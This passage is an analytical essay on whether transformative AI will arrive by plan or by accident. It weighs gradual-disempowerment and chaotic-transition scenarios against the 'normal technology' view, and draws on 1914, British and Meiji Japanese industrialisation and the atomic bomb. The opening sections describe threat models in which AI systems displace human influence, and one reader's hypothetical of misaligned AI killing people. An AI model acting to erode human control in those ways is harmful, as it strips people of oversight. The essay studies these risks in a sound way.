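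Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think people could lose control even if AI systems never coordinated to seek power. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well now. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because the systems depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because she earns one too.

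If AI did all this work better and more cheaply, companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to those that did not. States would face the same pressure from rival states. People's loss of influence would also spread from the economy to politics and culture, since companies that profited from replacing people could use the money to influence both in ways that made further replacement easier.

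In Carvalho's account, elites also stop needing workers but remain in charge. Kulveit and colleagues think the people at the top could lose control too. Politicians might still win elections but depend on AI for advice about which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. In the milder version, people are rich and the economy is growing, but they have little say in its direction. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. So a small group that held power over AI at the start might soon lose it, even if it had defeated all its human rivals.

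Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, finds it implausible that people would put up with this. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and resistance that could slow or redirect the process. He also expects serious conflict to begin before the most advanced AI exists, because people act on what they think is coming. In the same way, depositors who wrongly expect their bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

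This is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process. They answer that people might try to use the state and public opinion to protect their economic position, but that companies would be spending their growing wealth on influencing both. That gives reasons to expect a struggle but doesn't show who would win. If Jedlička is right, gradual disempowerment may be less gradual than its name suggests. Resistance could stop it, or could cause the kind of turmoil in which Hobbhahn expects something to go catastrophically wrong.

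### Was 1914 an accident?

Hobbhahn compares the mood of his scenario to the tension of the Cold War combined with the messy beginning of World War I. The comparison with 1914 is popular among people who expect chaos, but it assumes an answer to what caused the war, which historians have not settled. William Mulligan's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* (2016) describes how historians have shifted for a century between long-term causes and the contingent decisions of the last weeks of peace, with each consensus "fragile and short-lived".

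In the Treaty of Versailles, the victors blamed Germany and its allies for the First World War. By the 1930s, most historians blamed impersonal forces. Then, in 1961, the Hamburg historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had wanted to make their country a world power and had been willing to start a war to do it. He drew attention to a meeting in December 1912 at which the Kaiser discussed war with his military chiefs, and the chief of the general staff said that the sooner it came, the better. In July 1914, after a Bosnian Serb had assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia even if this meant war with Russia. Fischer saw this promise as a deliberate bid for power.

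According to Brewminate's *The Debate on the Origins of World War I*, most historians were not convinced by Fischer's claim that Germany decided on war in 1912 and then deliberately provoked it. Many did accept that Germany used the July crisis to unleash a war, but thought other governments had done so too.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) moved the debate over the causes of the First World War back towards accident. According to 1914-1918-online, it has had more impact on the international discussion than any other book. Clark spread the responsibility among Vienna, Belgrade, St Petersburg, Paris and Berlin. Governments were divided, so their rivals often could not tell who was making policy, and each government thought its own moves were defensive. Despite the title, Clark's leaders calculate and take risks, but they fail to see what those risks will lead to.

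If Clark is right, 1914 supports Hobbhahn quite well. Many people, pressed for time, made decisions they could justify, and together those decisions caused a war that hardly any of them wanted. If Fischer is right, 1914 looks more like the work of a small elite with a bad plan. Germany's leaders may have wanted a war, but not one that ended with Germany's defeat and the Kaiser in exile.

Hobbhahn's scenario can fit either reading because it does not require everyone to be innocent. Two of his five dangers involve a company or a country deciding to grab power. One government willing to gamble can be enough to start a disaster when everyone else is frightened and in a hurry. The dispute matters more for prevention. Hotlines and slower timetables might have helped the leaders Clark describes, who misunderstood each other. Leaders who wanted to fight would have needed deterring, and these measures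 would have done much less to restrain them.

The comparison has weaknesses whichever historian is right. In the decade before 1914, the European powers got through crises over Morocco and the Balkans without a general war, and the Cold War, the other half of Hobbhahn's comparison, ended without a nuclear one. The July crisis shows that a tense situation can lead to war, but it is little evidence of how often that happens. It also lasted only about five weeks, from the assassination to Britain's entry into the war. A transition of six months to three years would give people more time to reconsider, but also more chances for something to go wrong.

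### Is the scenario too loose to be useful?

Nearly any disaster would fit Hobbhahn's scenario. If the head of an AI company seized power, this would confirm both Hobbhahn's prediction and the coup report's. If nothing terrible happened, a believer in the scenario could say we had been lucky. Dahl made a similar complaint about theories of hidden rulers. Hobbhahn calls the scenario unsatisfying because he can't say exactly how it ends or which part of the problem people should work on.

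The conditions in Hobbhahn's scenario are much easier to test than its ending. Observers can estimate how far apart the leading developers are and check whether governments have made and practised plans. If one company were two years ahead of the rest, or if superintelligence turned out to be decades away, Hobbhahn would be wrong about how the danger arises. Demanding an exact ending would be unreasonable because, as Christiano points out, any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

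One of the conditions led to an argument under Hobbhahn's post. A reader thought Hobbhahn had left out warning shots, meaning accidents bad enough to alarm people but not irreversible. The reader said a single incident in which misaligned AI killed dozens of people would probably change the politics of AI, although he added that French voters had gone on accepting nuclear power while Germans and Italians had not. Hobbhahn replied that even severe loss of life would by then look small beside the benefits of AI. Such an incident would provide evidence about who was right. Christiano adds that people who are good at catching small failures may never get a medium-sized warning.

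In the earlier example of five independent 10% risks, eliminating one lowers the chance of catastrophe from 41% to 34%, while halving all five lowers it to 23%. So measures that reduce haste and mistrust in general may help more than a perfect solution to one danger. For that reason, one reader of the post suggested looking for ways to help the parties coordinate. Another wanted a standing emergency-response team. He and others had almost founded one, but a promised grant never arrived. He thought about $1 million would still be enough to create it.

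Hobbhahn advises going into "triage mode" and being sceptical of any project that has no clear way of helping within a year. This is good advice only if his timetable is about right, because it would mean neglecting research that takes longer to produce results. The arithmetic also doesn't show that halving five risks is feasible. It might be far harder than eliminating one, and the scenario gives no way to compare the effort each would take.

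### Will there be time to correct mistakes?

Unplanned change is not always dangerous. Nobody planned how electricity would alter daily life, and people mostly dealt with the problems as they came up. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect something similar with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that AI's large effects on the economy and society will take decades.

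Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a new AI method from developing products that use it, and from the much slower process by which people and organisations change how they work. Nearly 40 years passed after Edison's first central generating station before electricity did much for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Change is slower still where mistakes could do serious harm. One AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now old, and Windows on Theory puts ChatGPT's users at nearly a billion. But Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in how heavily people rely on AI than in how many have tried it.

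They also think that races between companies are an old problem with known remedies. American steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all cut corners on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Countries also have a reason to regulate, since an accident mostly harms the country that allowed it. They argue that this is why countries raced to build nuclear weapons but did not race to build nuclear power.

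If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, most of Hobbhahn's time pressure disappears. But they explicitly leave out military AI, which matters for at least two of his five dangers. They also assume that the risks come mainly from people using AI, not from companies developing it. In Hobbhahn's scenario, a handful of developers could race to superintelligence while most hospitals and factories were still learning to use the previous generation of AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* presses this point, predicting that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop, making today's estimates of its limits irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will more likely take over AI research gradually. Even if it happens faster, they expect the outside world to limit how quickly anyone can use the results.

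Their case for safety rests only partly on slow adoption. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they explain that slow adoption is their argument against sudden mass unemployment, and that they have a separate argument about misuse. They want resilience, meaning many defences spread across society, such as better computer security and screening of orders for dangerous biological materials. They prefer this to keeping powerful models out of most people's hands, which depends on a single chokepoint. Resilience would also help in Hobbhahn's scenario, because nobody would need to know in advance which danger will strike first. But it would do more against a hacker or a terrorist than against a country that had gained a decisive military advantage.

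Slow change can also go uncorrected. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as an example. Investigators can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act. On Windows on Theory, Barak similarly contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change. Gradual disempowerment would be more like social media or climate change, since there might be no single accident to investigate and the economic figures might look excellent. The people who needed to correct it would also be losing the means to do so. Having decades to act would therefore help less with the kind of failure that Kulveit and colleagues fear than with failures that are easier to see.

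## Industrialisation without a plan in Britain and with one in Japan

British governments did not plan the first factories, and they were slow to deal with the harm the factories did, though they had decades to do so. Britain became the first industrial country between about 1760 and 1850 because many inventors, merchants, mine owners and labourers each tried to make a better living. Japan adopted much the same technologies after 1868, but its small group of rulers had announced that they would strengthen the country by learning from abroad. Because the technologies were similar, comparing the two countries gives some idea of what a plan adds.

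### How Britain industrialised without a planner

In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of raw cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, the latest machines had cut this to 300 hours, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), by the MIT economists Acemoglu and Johnson. Cotton grew from about 1% of the British economy in the early 1780s to 7–8% thirty years later.

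British wool and silk producers did not want a domestic cotton industry, but they helped start one by obtaining restrictions on imports of cotton cloth. Merchants imported raw cotton instead, and British workers made the cloth. Better handlooms increased the demand for yarn, which encouraged people to invent spinning machines. These made yarn so cheap that handloom weavers prospered, until factory owners mechanised weaving too. This is an example of what Merton called unanticipated consequences.

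The British state did affect industrialisation, for example by granting patents and authorising canals. It also tried to protect a lead it already had by banning skilled craftsmen from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But no minister in 1760 had proposed to turn a farming and trading country into an industrial one.

Historians disagree about why industrialisation began in Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen emphasises high wages and cheap coal. A machine that saved labour and burned fuel was worth inventing in Britain, but might not have paid for itself in a country with cheaper workers and more expensive coal. In this account, individual inventors were replaceable, because anyone in Britain faced the same prices and had the same reason to look for such machines. Luck had more to do with the prices themselves, which depended on Britain's geology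 and its earlier success in trade.

Joel Mokyr, another economic historian, gives more weight to ideas. High wages may make people want a machine, but they don't give anyone the knowledge to build it. Mokyr thinks the Enlightenment helped because Europeans wrote down what engineers and craftsmen knew, so others could learn from it. On this view, history could more easily have gone differently, since rulers or churches might have suppressed the new ideas. But Europe had many rival states, and a thinker in trouble in one could often move to another.

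Kenneth Pomeranz, a historian of China, thinks that the most advanced part of China was about as well off as England until well into the eighteenth century. Both were running short of land and fuel. Britain escaped because it had coal in convenient places and because the Americas supplied goods, including cotton, that would otherwise have required land at home. Acemoglu and Johnson report that Britain's yearly imports of raw cotton rose from 26 million pounds in the early 1790s to 300 million in the early 1830s, and enslaved people in the United States grew much of it. Of the three explanations, this one makes Britain's success depend most on luck. The conquest and slavery were deliberate, but the people responsible weren't trying to create an industrial economy.

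These explanations don't require a planner, and under any of them a different prime minister in 1760 would have made little difference. If Allen is right, nobody planned Britain's industrialisation, but by the late eighteenth century it was hard to avoid. People who expect events to decide how transformative AI arrives sometimes assume that an unplanned outcome could easily have been different.

### Engels' pause

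Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, described the misery of England's workers in 1845. The economy had been growing for decades, but real wages (wages adjusted for changes in prices) had hardly risen. In *Engels’ pause*, Allen (2009) names this period after Engels and compares it with the one that followed.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
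| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen explains both periods with one small model of the economy. In the model, output depends on land, capital and labour, and better technology makes each worker count as more than one. After 1800, inventions increased this effective supply of labour faster than people could build factories, houses and machines to go with it. Capital became scarce, and because firms couldn't easily manage with less of it, its owners earned more.

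The yearly profit rate rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Capital's share of national income equals the profit rate multiplied by the ratio of capital to yearly output. Allen's figures imply that this ratio stayed at about two, so capital's share also doubled, from about 20% to just over 40%. Labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50%.

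In the model, all savings come from the income of property owners. Higher profits therefore paid for more investment, and by about 1850 the capital stock had caught up with the technology. Wages then began to rise with output. Allen also ran the model without some of the historical changes. When productivity kept growing at its pre-industrial rate, the economy didn't grow and inequality didn't rise. When productivity growth sped up but the population stayed the same, wages rose with output without a pause.

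Allen concludes that we can explain the pause without accidents such as the Napoleonic Wars. His evidence is good but not conclusive. He had estimates of national output for only five years between 1760 and 1860, and filled in the rest. He also set up the model to match the income shares of 1770 and 1860, so the real test is the timing in between, which the model gets right.

Other economic historians dispute the facts. Gregory Clark thinks workers gained more than property owners, but Allen rejects the price index behind this claim and says that even Clark's figures show a pause. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, agrees that output per worker grew faster than what workers could buy with their pay, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true if the prices of the things workers bought rose relative to the prices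 of the things they made. In that case, the causes of high food prices, such as war, bad harvests and tariffs on imported grain, may have mattered more than Allen thinks.

### Who decided who gained

Acemoglu and Johnson object for a different reason to the idea that the pause simply happened. They argue that technology did not determine how workers would fare, and that the long hours, harsh factories and low pay "were choices". Handloom weavers' pay fell from about 240 pence a week in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820, a drop of more than half after adjusting for prices. About 240,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1820, partly because there was little other work and partly because they hated factory discipline.

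The weavers had few ways to defend themselves. Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. The law forbade workers to bargain together, but the government didn't enforce it against factory owners who agreed not to hire each other's former employees. In Manchester in 1819, the authorities used force to break up a political reform demonstration of perhaps 60,000 people.

Two Acts of Parliament fit this argument because textile machinery required neither of them. The Luddite protests began in 1811, when stocking knitters in the English Midlands smashed the frames of employers who were driving down their pay, and spread to other textile workers. To protect employers' machines, Parliament passed the Frame-Breaking Act of 1812, which made destroying a frame punishable by death. The Factory Act of 1833 protected the youngest workers by banning most textile mills from employing children under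 nine, limiting the hours of older children and creating inspectors to enforce the rules.

But neither law was part of a plan for an industrial society. Parliament passed the first in response to riots and the second in response to a campaign for a ten-hour day, which the law did not grant. The elite was also divided. Landowners still dominated politics, and Acemoglu and Johnson observe that factory owners were more directly in conflict with workers than the aristocracy was. This made it easier for landowners to vote for factory inspectors. British elites could steer who gained from industrialisation, but they were reacting to a process they had not started and did not understand well. David Ricardo, one of the best economists of the time, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but had changed his mind by 1821.

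Allen thinks wages could not have kept up with output, because property owners needed a larger share of income to save enough for the new capital. This partly follows from his assumption that only property owners save. A government could instead have taxed people and invested the money, although taxpayers would then have had less to spend. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if they apply to different things. Slow wage growth across the country may have been hard to avoid while Britain was building its cities and factories. But Parliament could have let workers bargain and stopped young children from working in mills long before it did.

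### Japan's rulers and their programme

Japan had restricted contact with foreigners for more than two centuries when American warships arrived near its capital in 1853. Its military government, the shogunate, opened the country to Western trade in 1858. In 1868, samurai from a few powerful domains, chiefly Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogunate in the name of the teenage Emperor Meiji, and a small group of them governed from then on. Their Charter Oath, a five-sentence statement of aims, promised that "knowledge shall be sought throughout the world" to strengthen imperial rule.

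The plan began with a change of goal, because many of the new rulers had previously wanted to expel the foreigners. According to the historian Hatano, many people expected the return of imperial rule to bring back seclusion. By 1868, however, Western navies had bombarded both Satsuma and Chōshū, and the leaders of both domains had concluded that Japan could not drive the foreigners out without first learning from them.

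The leaders first needed control of the country, where more than 250 lords still ruled their own domains with their own soldiers and taxes. In 1869, the lords formally returned their lands to the emperor but stayed on as governors. In 1871, the government brought loyal troops to Tokyo, abolished the domains and replaced them with prefectures run by its own officials. To make this easier for the lords to accept, it gave them generous incomes and took over their domains' debts. Reformers who rule without elections usually have to choose between reform and stability. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, argues that Japan avoided this choice through "elite redeployment", in which members of the old ruling class took positions in the new order.

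Later in 1871, about a hundred officials and students, including several of the most powerful men in Japan, left for the United States and Europe on the Iwakura Mission. They stayed away for almost two years. They had hoped to begin renegotiating Japan's unequal treaties with the West but made no progress. Their study of Western society was much more useful. Shinichi Kitaoka, in a Government of Japan article, says the mission's members came to realise that the military power of Western countries rested on their industry.

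The ministers who stayed behind had agreed not to make major changes while the mission was away, but they made several. In 1873, they introduced conscription, which turned commoners into soldiers and ended the samurai's exclusive right to bear arms. That year they also replaced the tax on the rice harvest with a cash tax of 3% of the value of the land. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, trace the idea for the land tax to Kanda Takahira, an official who had translated a book on economics. By 1884, Japan was collecting eight times as much tax per person as China, and the revenue paid for schools, foreign experts and much else that Chinese reformers could not afford.

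The government also built model factories to show how modern industry worked. The best known was a silk mill at Tomioka, which opened in 1872 with French machinery and French instructors. Others made cotton yarn, cement and glass, and the state also ran mines and shipyards. Most of its factories lost money, and in the 1880s it sold most of its industrial businesses, often cheaply. The buyers included Mitsui and Mitsubishi, which became two of Japan's largest business groups.

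The constitution came last. Itō Hirobumi, one of the leaders, went to Europe in 1882 to study constitutions and preferred the Prussian model, under which the monarch kept much of his power. The emperor presented the constitution to the nation in 1889, and an elected parliament met the following year. *Citizenship and National Identity in Early Meiji Japan, 1868–1889* lists what the new rulers had created in little more than 25 years, including a national army, a national tax system, universal education and private ownership of land.

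### What the leaders improvised

The reforms were less like a programme drawn up in 1868 than they look when set out in this order. The leaders broadly agreed on the end, which they summed up in the slogan "rich country, strong army", but disagreed about nearly everything else. *The Flexible Structure of Politics in Meiji Japan* (Banno and Ohno, 2010) describes how the early goals split into four rival ones: a constitution, a national assembly, industrialisation and military expeditions abroad. Leaders changed their alliances as events made one goal or another more urgent.

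The worst split began in 1873. The members of the Iwakura Mission came home to find their colleagues preparing for a confrontation with Korea that could have led to war. The returning members thought Japan was too weak for a war and stopped the plan. Saigō Takamori, a hero of the revolution of 1868, resigned and went home to Satsuma. In 1876, the government banned most samurai from wearing swords and replaced their hereditary incomes with bonds, because it could no longer afford to pay them. The next year, Saigō led the samurai of Satsuma in a rebellion, and it took the new conscript army several months to defeat him.

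Conscription, a planned reform, helped the government survive a revolt that it had not planned for and that its other reforms had helped to cause. But the government paid for the war largely by printing money, and prices rose. The new land tax was supposed to make the budget predictable, but it brought in a fixed amount of cash, which bought less and less as prices rose.

Matsukata Masayoshi became finance minister in 1881 and did the opposite, cutting spending, raising taxes and withdrawing paper money. Prices fell sharply, and farmers had to pay the same cash tax out of much lower earnings. Many lost their land. The University of Texas lecture notes *Meiji Politics* record two uprisings in the autumn of 1884, in which protesters attacked landlords over land seizures.

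Lack of money also explains much about the sale of the model factories, though the sale could look like the final step of a plan, since the government had meant the factories to teach private business. In 1880 it offered them on strict terms that attracted few buyers, and it sold most of them only after easing those terms. The government also improvised the timetable for the constitution. After a scandal in 1881 over a proposal to sell state property cheaply to a well-connected group, it cancelled the sale, expelled a minister who wanted a British-style parliament, and promised a national assembly by 1890.

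Japan became rich and strong enough to keep its independence, which was its leaders' stated goal. They had the means, since they had taken control of the army and the taxes early on. But they lacked the third part of a coherent plan, a provision for steps that fail. They managed without it because they had enough power and time to change course. This is closer to Lindblom's muddling through than to a master plan, although Japan's leaders mostly agreed on their goal, which Lindblom's officials did not have to do.

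The founders also made a mistake whose effects took decades to appear. The constitution made the army and navy answerable to the emperor, so the cabinet did not control them. This worked while the founders were alive, because they knew each other and could settle disputes informally. After they died, nobody had the same authority, and in the 1930s army officers pulled Japan into war in China. Shimizu, who writes about the constitution's history, also observes that rapid modernisation disrupted Japan's traditional order and left society unstable.

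### Did having something to copy make planning possible?

Japan's leaders could visit countries that already had railways and steelworks, ask how they raised taxes, and hire people who had done the job before. Nobody in Britain could do this in 1760. Japan's planners could see what they were aiming for in Britain or Prussia, and other countries had already worked out many of the steps. This may be why such a small group could plan so much.

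Juhász and colleagues show that even copying took a lot of work. In 1870, 84% of the world's technical books were in English, French, German or Italian. Japanese had very few, and it lacked words for much of what the foreign books described. Private translators could not easily solve this problem, because each might invent a different word for the same machine, and anyone could paraphrase a finished translation without paying for it. The government produced dictionaries with standard terms and then paid for translations. At least 74% of the translators of technical books whom Juhász and colleagues could trace worked for the government. Translators had put only eight Western technical books into Japanese between 1500 and 1860, but the total reached 608 by 1900.

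Because books could not teach everything, the Japanese government hired about 2,400 foreigners as teachers and advisers. One of its purchasing agents recommended that each machine brought home be accompanied by a "live machine", meaning a foreign instructor. The government also made elementary schooling compulsory in 1872, against the wishes of many parents, and by 1890 about nine in ten boys were enrolled.

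The results took more than fifteen years to show in Japan's exports. In 1883, most exports were still raw materials and other primary products. Manufactured goods had made up about a quarter of exports since the revolution in 1868, but their share began to rise in 1884 and had more than doubled by 1896. Juhász and colleagues connect this rise to the supply of technical books, which caught up with the West's in the mid-1880s.

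One test of the connection compared the language of technical manuals for each industry with the language of British patents from 1780 to 1852. A close match suggests that an industry could use a lot of British technology. Textiles matched closely, while charcoal-making matched less well. In Japan, industries with a match score one standard deviation higher had annual export growth about 12 percentage points higher. This pattern appeared only after the books became available in Japanese, and it was generally absent in other non-Western regions.

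This is strong evidence that access to written knowledge helped. How much it helped is less certain, because other things changed in Japan in the same years. For instance, Matsukata had stabilised the currency, which might have helped industries that needed expensive machines the most. Juhász and colleagues suggest only that access to technical knowledge may have been necessary, and say it was not sufficient.

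The delay is also a reason not to give the planners too much credit. Many of their best-known reforms, including modern banks and railways, were common in other countries that did not industrialise. Juhász and colleagues cite earlier research on investors' reactions, which found that the land tax and the gold standard mattered but that the constitution and the central bank made no measurable difference. Japan's leaders copied many things without knowing which would work, including Western clothes and hairstyles, which probably did nothing for productivity. Ma and Rubin (2024), in *Ideology and economic change*, compare this kind of borrowing to reverse engineering, since the borrower can see the results but not which parts produce them.

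China had the same models to copy as Japan but did not make a similar change until after Japan defeated it in the war of 1894–95, so having a model was clearly not enough. Ma and Rubin attribute the difference partly to politics. Japan before 1868 had many semi-independent domains, some of which were quicker to try Western ideas, whereas China had a centralised bureaucracy that tended to protect the existing order. The defeat was impossible to explain away within China's official ideology, and Chinese reformers then borrowed from Japan, whose culture was closer to their own. Ma, Rubin and Yin (2026), in *On the Origins of Modern East Asia*, put more emphasis on how each country acquired knowledge but also treat political centralisation as important.

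*Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* gives another reason. When Western powers threatened a small state, it had a clear incentive to centralise and modernise, but the same threat pulled a large state in conflicting directions. The theories differ on whether Japan's advantage was its divided past or its size, but in each, the model worked only for a country already in a position to use it. Japan seems to have needed many competing domains to discover that the West was worth copying, and then a few people with central power to copy it nationwide.

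Nobody planning for transformative AI can send a mission to a society that already has it. The lack of early knowledge that Collingridge described is therefore worst for whoever builds it first. A company or country that comes second can copy the leader's technology and learn from its mistakes, so it may be able to plan better. But Japan had that chance because Britain's lead of about a century did not shut it out. If the first to build superintelligence could make its lead permanent, a second country might not be able to succeed.

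## The atomic bomb and the failed plan to control it

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it could not make this lead permanent. Although it had built the bomb through one of the most ambitious plans in history, its plan for controlling the bomb afterwards got no further than a vote at the United Nations.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If a neutron split an atom and the atom released two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and so on until the reaction released enough energy to power or destroy a city. Nobody yet knew of a substance that would behave this way. Szilard had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic war, so he gave his patent to the British navy to keep it secret.

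In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that neutrons split uranium atoms, and he published almost immediately. The philosopher Toby Ord describes what followed in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). Szilard, now in New York, wanted to ask Enrico Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie to keep quiet about chain reactions, because he thought they were likely to work out the idea for themselves. A bad cold delayed him, but the delay probably made little difference, since Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all had the idea independently within about a week.

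Fermi wanted to publish, but when he discussed it in March 1939 with Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, they both wanted secrecy. Fermi gave way, on the grounds that this was a democracy and he was in the minority. But Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results in March and April, including a measurement showing that uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. On 29 April, the *New York Times* ran an article about the possibility of huge explosions, and German officials and scientists held a secret meeting on fission.

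Szilard's plan failed because it needed everyone's agreement and he could only ask for it. A single defector could ruin it, as in a coup plot with many members. Ord connects this with the "unilateralist's curse". When any one party can act alone, the most optimistic party decides for everyone, even if most of the others think the action is a mistake.

Szilard had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite worked well in a reactor. The Germans measured graphite wrongly, rejected it, and came to depend on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies sabotaged. But it isn't clear that secrecy kept the Germans from using graphite, since Soviet physicists published a correct measurement in a prominent journal in 1940 and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. Secrecy also alerted the Soviets, who realised that the Americans must be working on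 a bomb when the names of leading physicists disappeared from the journals.

### How the Manhattan Project succeeded

In August 1939, Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, but it was badly run and had little money. Britain made faster progress. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had fled the Nazis, calculated in early 1940 that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, the form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. An earlier published estimate was 44 tons.

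By July 1941, a British committee had written a report on how to build the bomb, and it sent a copy to Washington. Lyman Briggs, who ran the American committee, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian working on the British programme, eventually flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told the physicist Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men lobbied for a much larger American effort. In September 1942, the US government gave the work top priority and put General Leslie Groves in charge. It spent more than 100 times as much on the bomb in the next three years as in the previous three.

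The Manhattan Project cost $1.83 billion up to August 1945, equal to nine days of American war spending. At its peak in June 1944, it employed about 125,000 people, or nearly one American in a thousand. Working conditions were bad and many people left, so about 500,000 worked on it at one time or another.

The Manhattan Project is a very good example of a coherent plan. It had a clear goal and the means to reach it, and it allowed unusually well for steps that might fail. Groves's teams worked on two different bombs at once, one using uranium-235 and one using plutonium, a new element made in reactors. They also tried several methods of separating uranium-235. When they found that the simplest bomb design would not work with plutonium, they had already started thinking about an alternative, in which explosives compress the plutonium. The two bombs were so different that they had few problems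 in common, but American crews dropped them on Japan within three days of each other.

Even this plan went ahead partly because the planners didn't know how expensive and difficult it would be. The British report had estimated that a uranium plant would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times as much. Ord suggests that if the Americans had known earlier how hard the plutonium bomb would be, they might have given up on it.

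The timing could also easily have been different. Ord thinks several individuals may have changed the date of the first bomb, perhaps by a year or more, and he doubts that the United States could have finished one during the war without British help. If Oliphant had stayed in Britain, Japan might well have surrendered or been invaded before a bomb was ready. But someone would probably have built one before long, because all five major powers had started programmes.

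Many of the scientists had joined the project because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But Germany had stopped trying to build one in 1942, and it surrendered two months before the first American test. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that the Germans would fail.

### A few people decide to use it

Roosevelt kept decisions about the bomb within a small political committee. His science adviser, Vannevar Bush, told the atomic scientists not to discuss policy or even suggest ideas about it. Ord considers this a large mistake, because the scientists did some of the best thinking about the bomb and the politicians gave it little time.

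In June 1945, a group of Manhattan Project scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, sent the government a report on the bomb. The Franck Report warned that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long. It predicted that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make an international agreement harder to reach, and it proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place instead. Four senior scientists who advised the government, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, considered various demonstrations and reluctantly concluded that none would work. In July, Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman to tell Japan the surrender terms and give it a chance to accept them before using the bomb, but the petition never reached him.

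Truman and a handful of advisers decided to use a weapon that most members of Congress had never heard of. They wanted to avoid an invasion of Japan, which they expected to kill far more people than the bombs. They also had reasons to finish the war before the Soviet Union joined it. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that July, said Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion.

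Ord argues that the Allies faced a choice between bombing and invasion only because they demanded unconditional surrender, and that they demanded it because of a slip of the tongue by Roosevelt in 1943. Roosevelt later said the phrase had just popped into his mind, but it was in his notes for the occasion. This may be another case in which a leader's recollections are poor evidence of what he planned.

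Chance played a larger part in deciding which cities the Americans destroyed. Groves wanted to bomb Kyoto, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, insisted on removing it from the target list because of its cultural importance. On 9 August, the crew carrying the second bomb flew to Kokura, could not see the target through cloud and smoke, and went on to Nagasaki. Tens of thousands of people lived or died because of Stimson's view of Kyoto and the weather over Kokura, but neither determined whether the United States would use the bomb. A third bomb would have been ready ten days after the second.

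### Oppenheimer's plan and Baruch's

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before anyone used it, hoping to avoid an arms race. He met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. Ord thinks Bohr convinced Roosevelt and that only Churchill stood in the way. The historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe disagree. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), they say they think Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt wrongly believing he had succeeded. They also mention Roosevelt's reputation for not disagreeing with people to their faces, which might explain both versions.

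Serious planning began only after Hiroshima. In January 1946, the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission, and Byrnes asked a committee to develop an American proposal. Its leaders were Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company. Neither knew much about atomic energy, so Oppenheimer taught the group the physics and then wrote most of its report.

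The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, completed in March, assumed that inspecting each country's atomic plants would not be enough. It proposed an international authority that would own all the uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Inspectors would not have to judge what a government intended to do with such a plant, because no government would be allowed to have one. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that if the arrangement collapsed, no country would have a great advantage. The United States would hand over its own plants and bombs in stages.

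The report had weaknesses. It relied on treating reactor fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb, which did not work in practice. It barely covered punishment, and it left open whether the United Nations would keep the American bombs or destroy them, probably because the plan's supporters disagreed. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan depended on openness and on cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

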